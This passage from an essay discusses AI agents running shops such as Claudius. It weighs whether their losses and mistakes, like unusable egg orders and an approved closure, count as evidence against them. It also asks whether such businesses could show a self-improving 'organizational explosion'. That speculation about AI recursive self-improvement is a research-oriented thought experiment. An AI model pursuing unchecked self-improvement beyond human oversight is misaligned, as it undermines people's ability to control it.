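None of these trials had a comparison, such as a similar shop with the same budget and a human manager. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, and a bad location or a weak idea could cause the same losses as a bad agent. The specific mistakes are better evidence against the agents than the losses are, because few human managers would order eggs that nobody could cook or approve a day off that closed the shop.

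Evidence of these mistakes also goes out of date quickly. Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within months. But the improvements came from outside the shop, as Anthropic supplied better models and people at Anthropic and Andon added tools and checklists. Claudius itself often repeated errors that customers had pointed out. The shop's own k, which in Yudkowsky's threshold is the further gain that each gain makes possible, was close to zero.

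Shops and cafés are also a poor place to look for an organizational explosion, because each new branch needs its own lease and staff and adds to the AI manager's computing costs. Andon cofounder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that agents do better the simpler the business is, and that vending machines suit them best. An agent running a software company would be a more direct test, because it could improve its own product and tools and sell copies at little cost. Its owners would have to withhold new models and human fixes for long enough to see whether each improvement made the next one easier.
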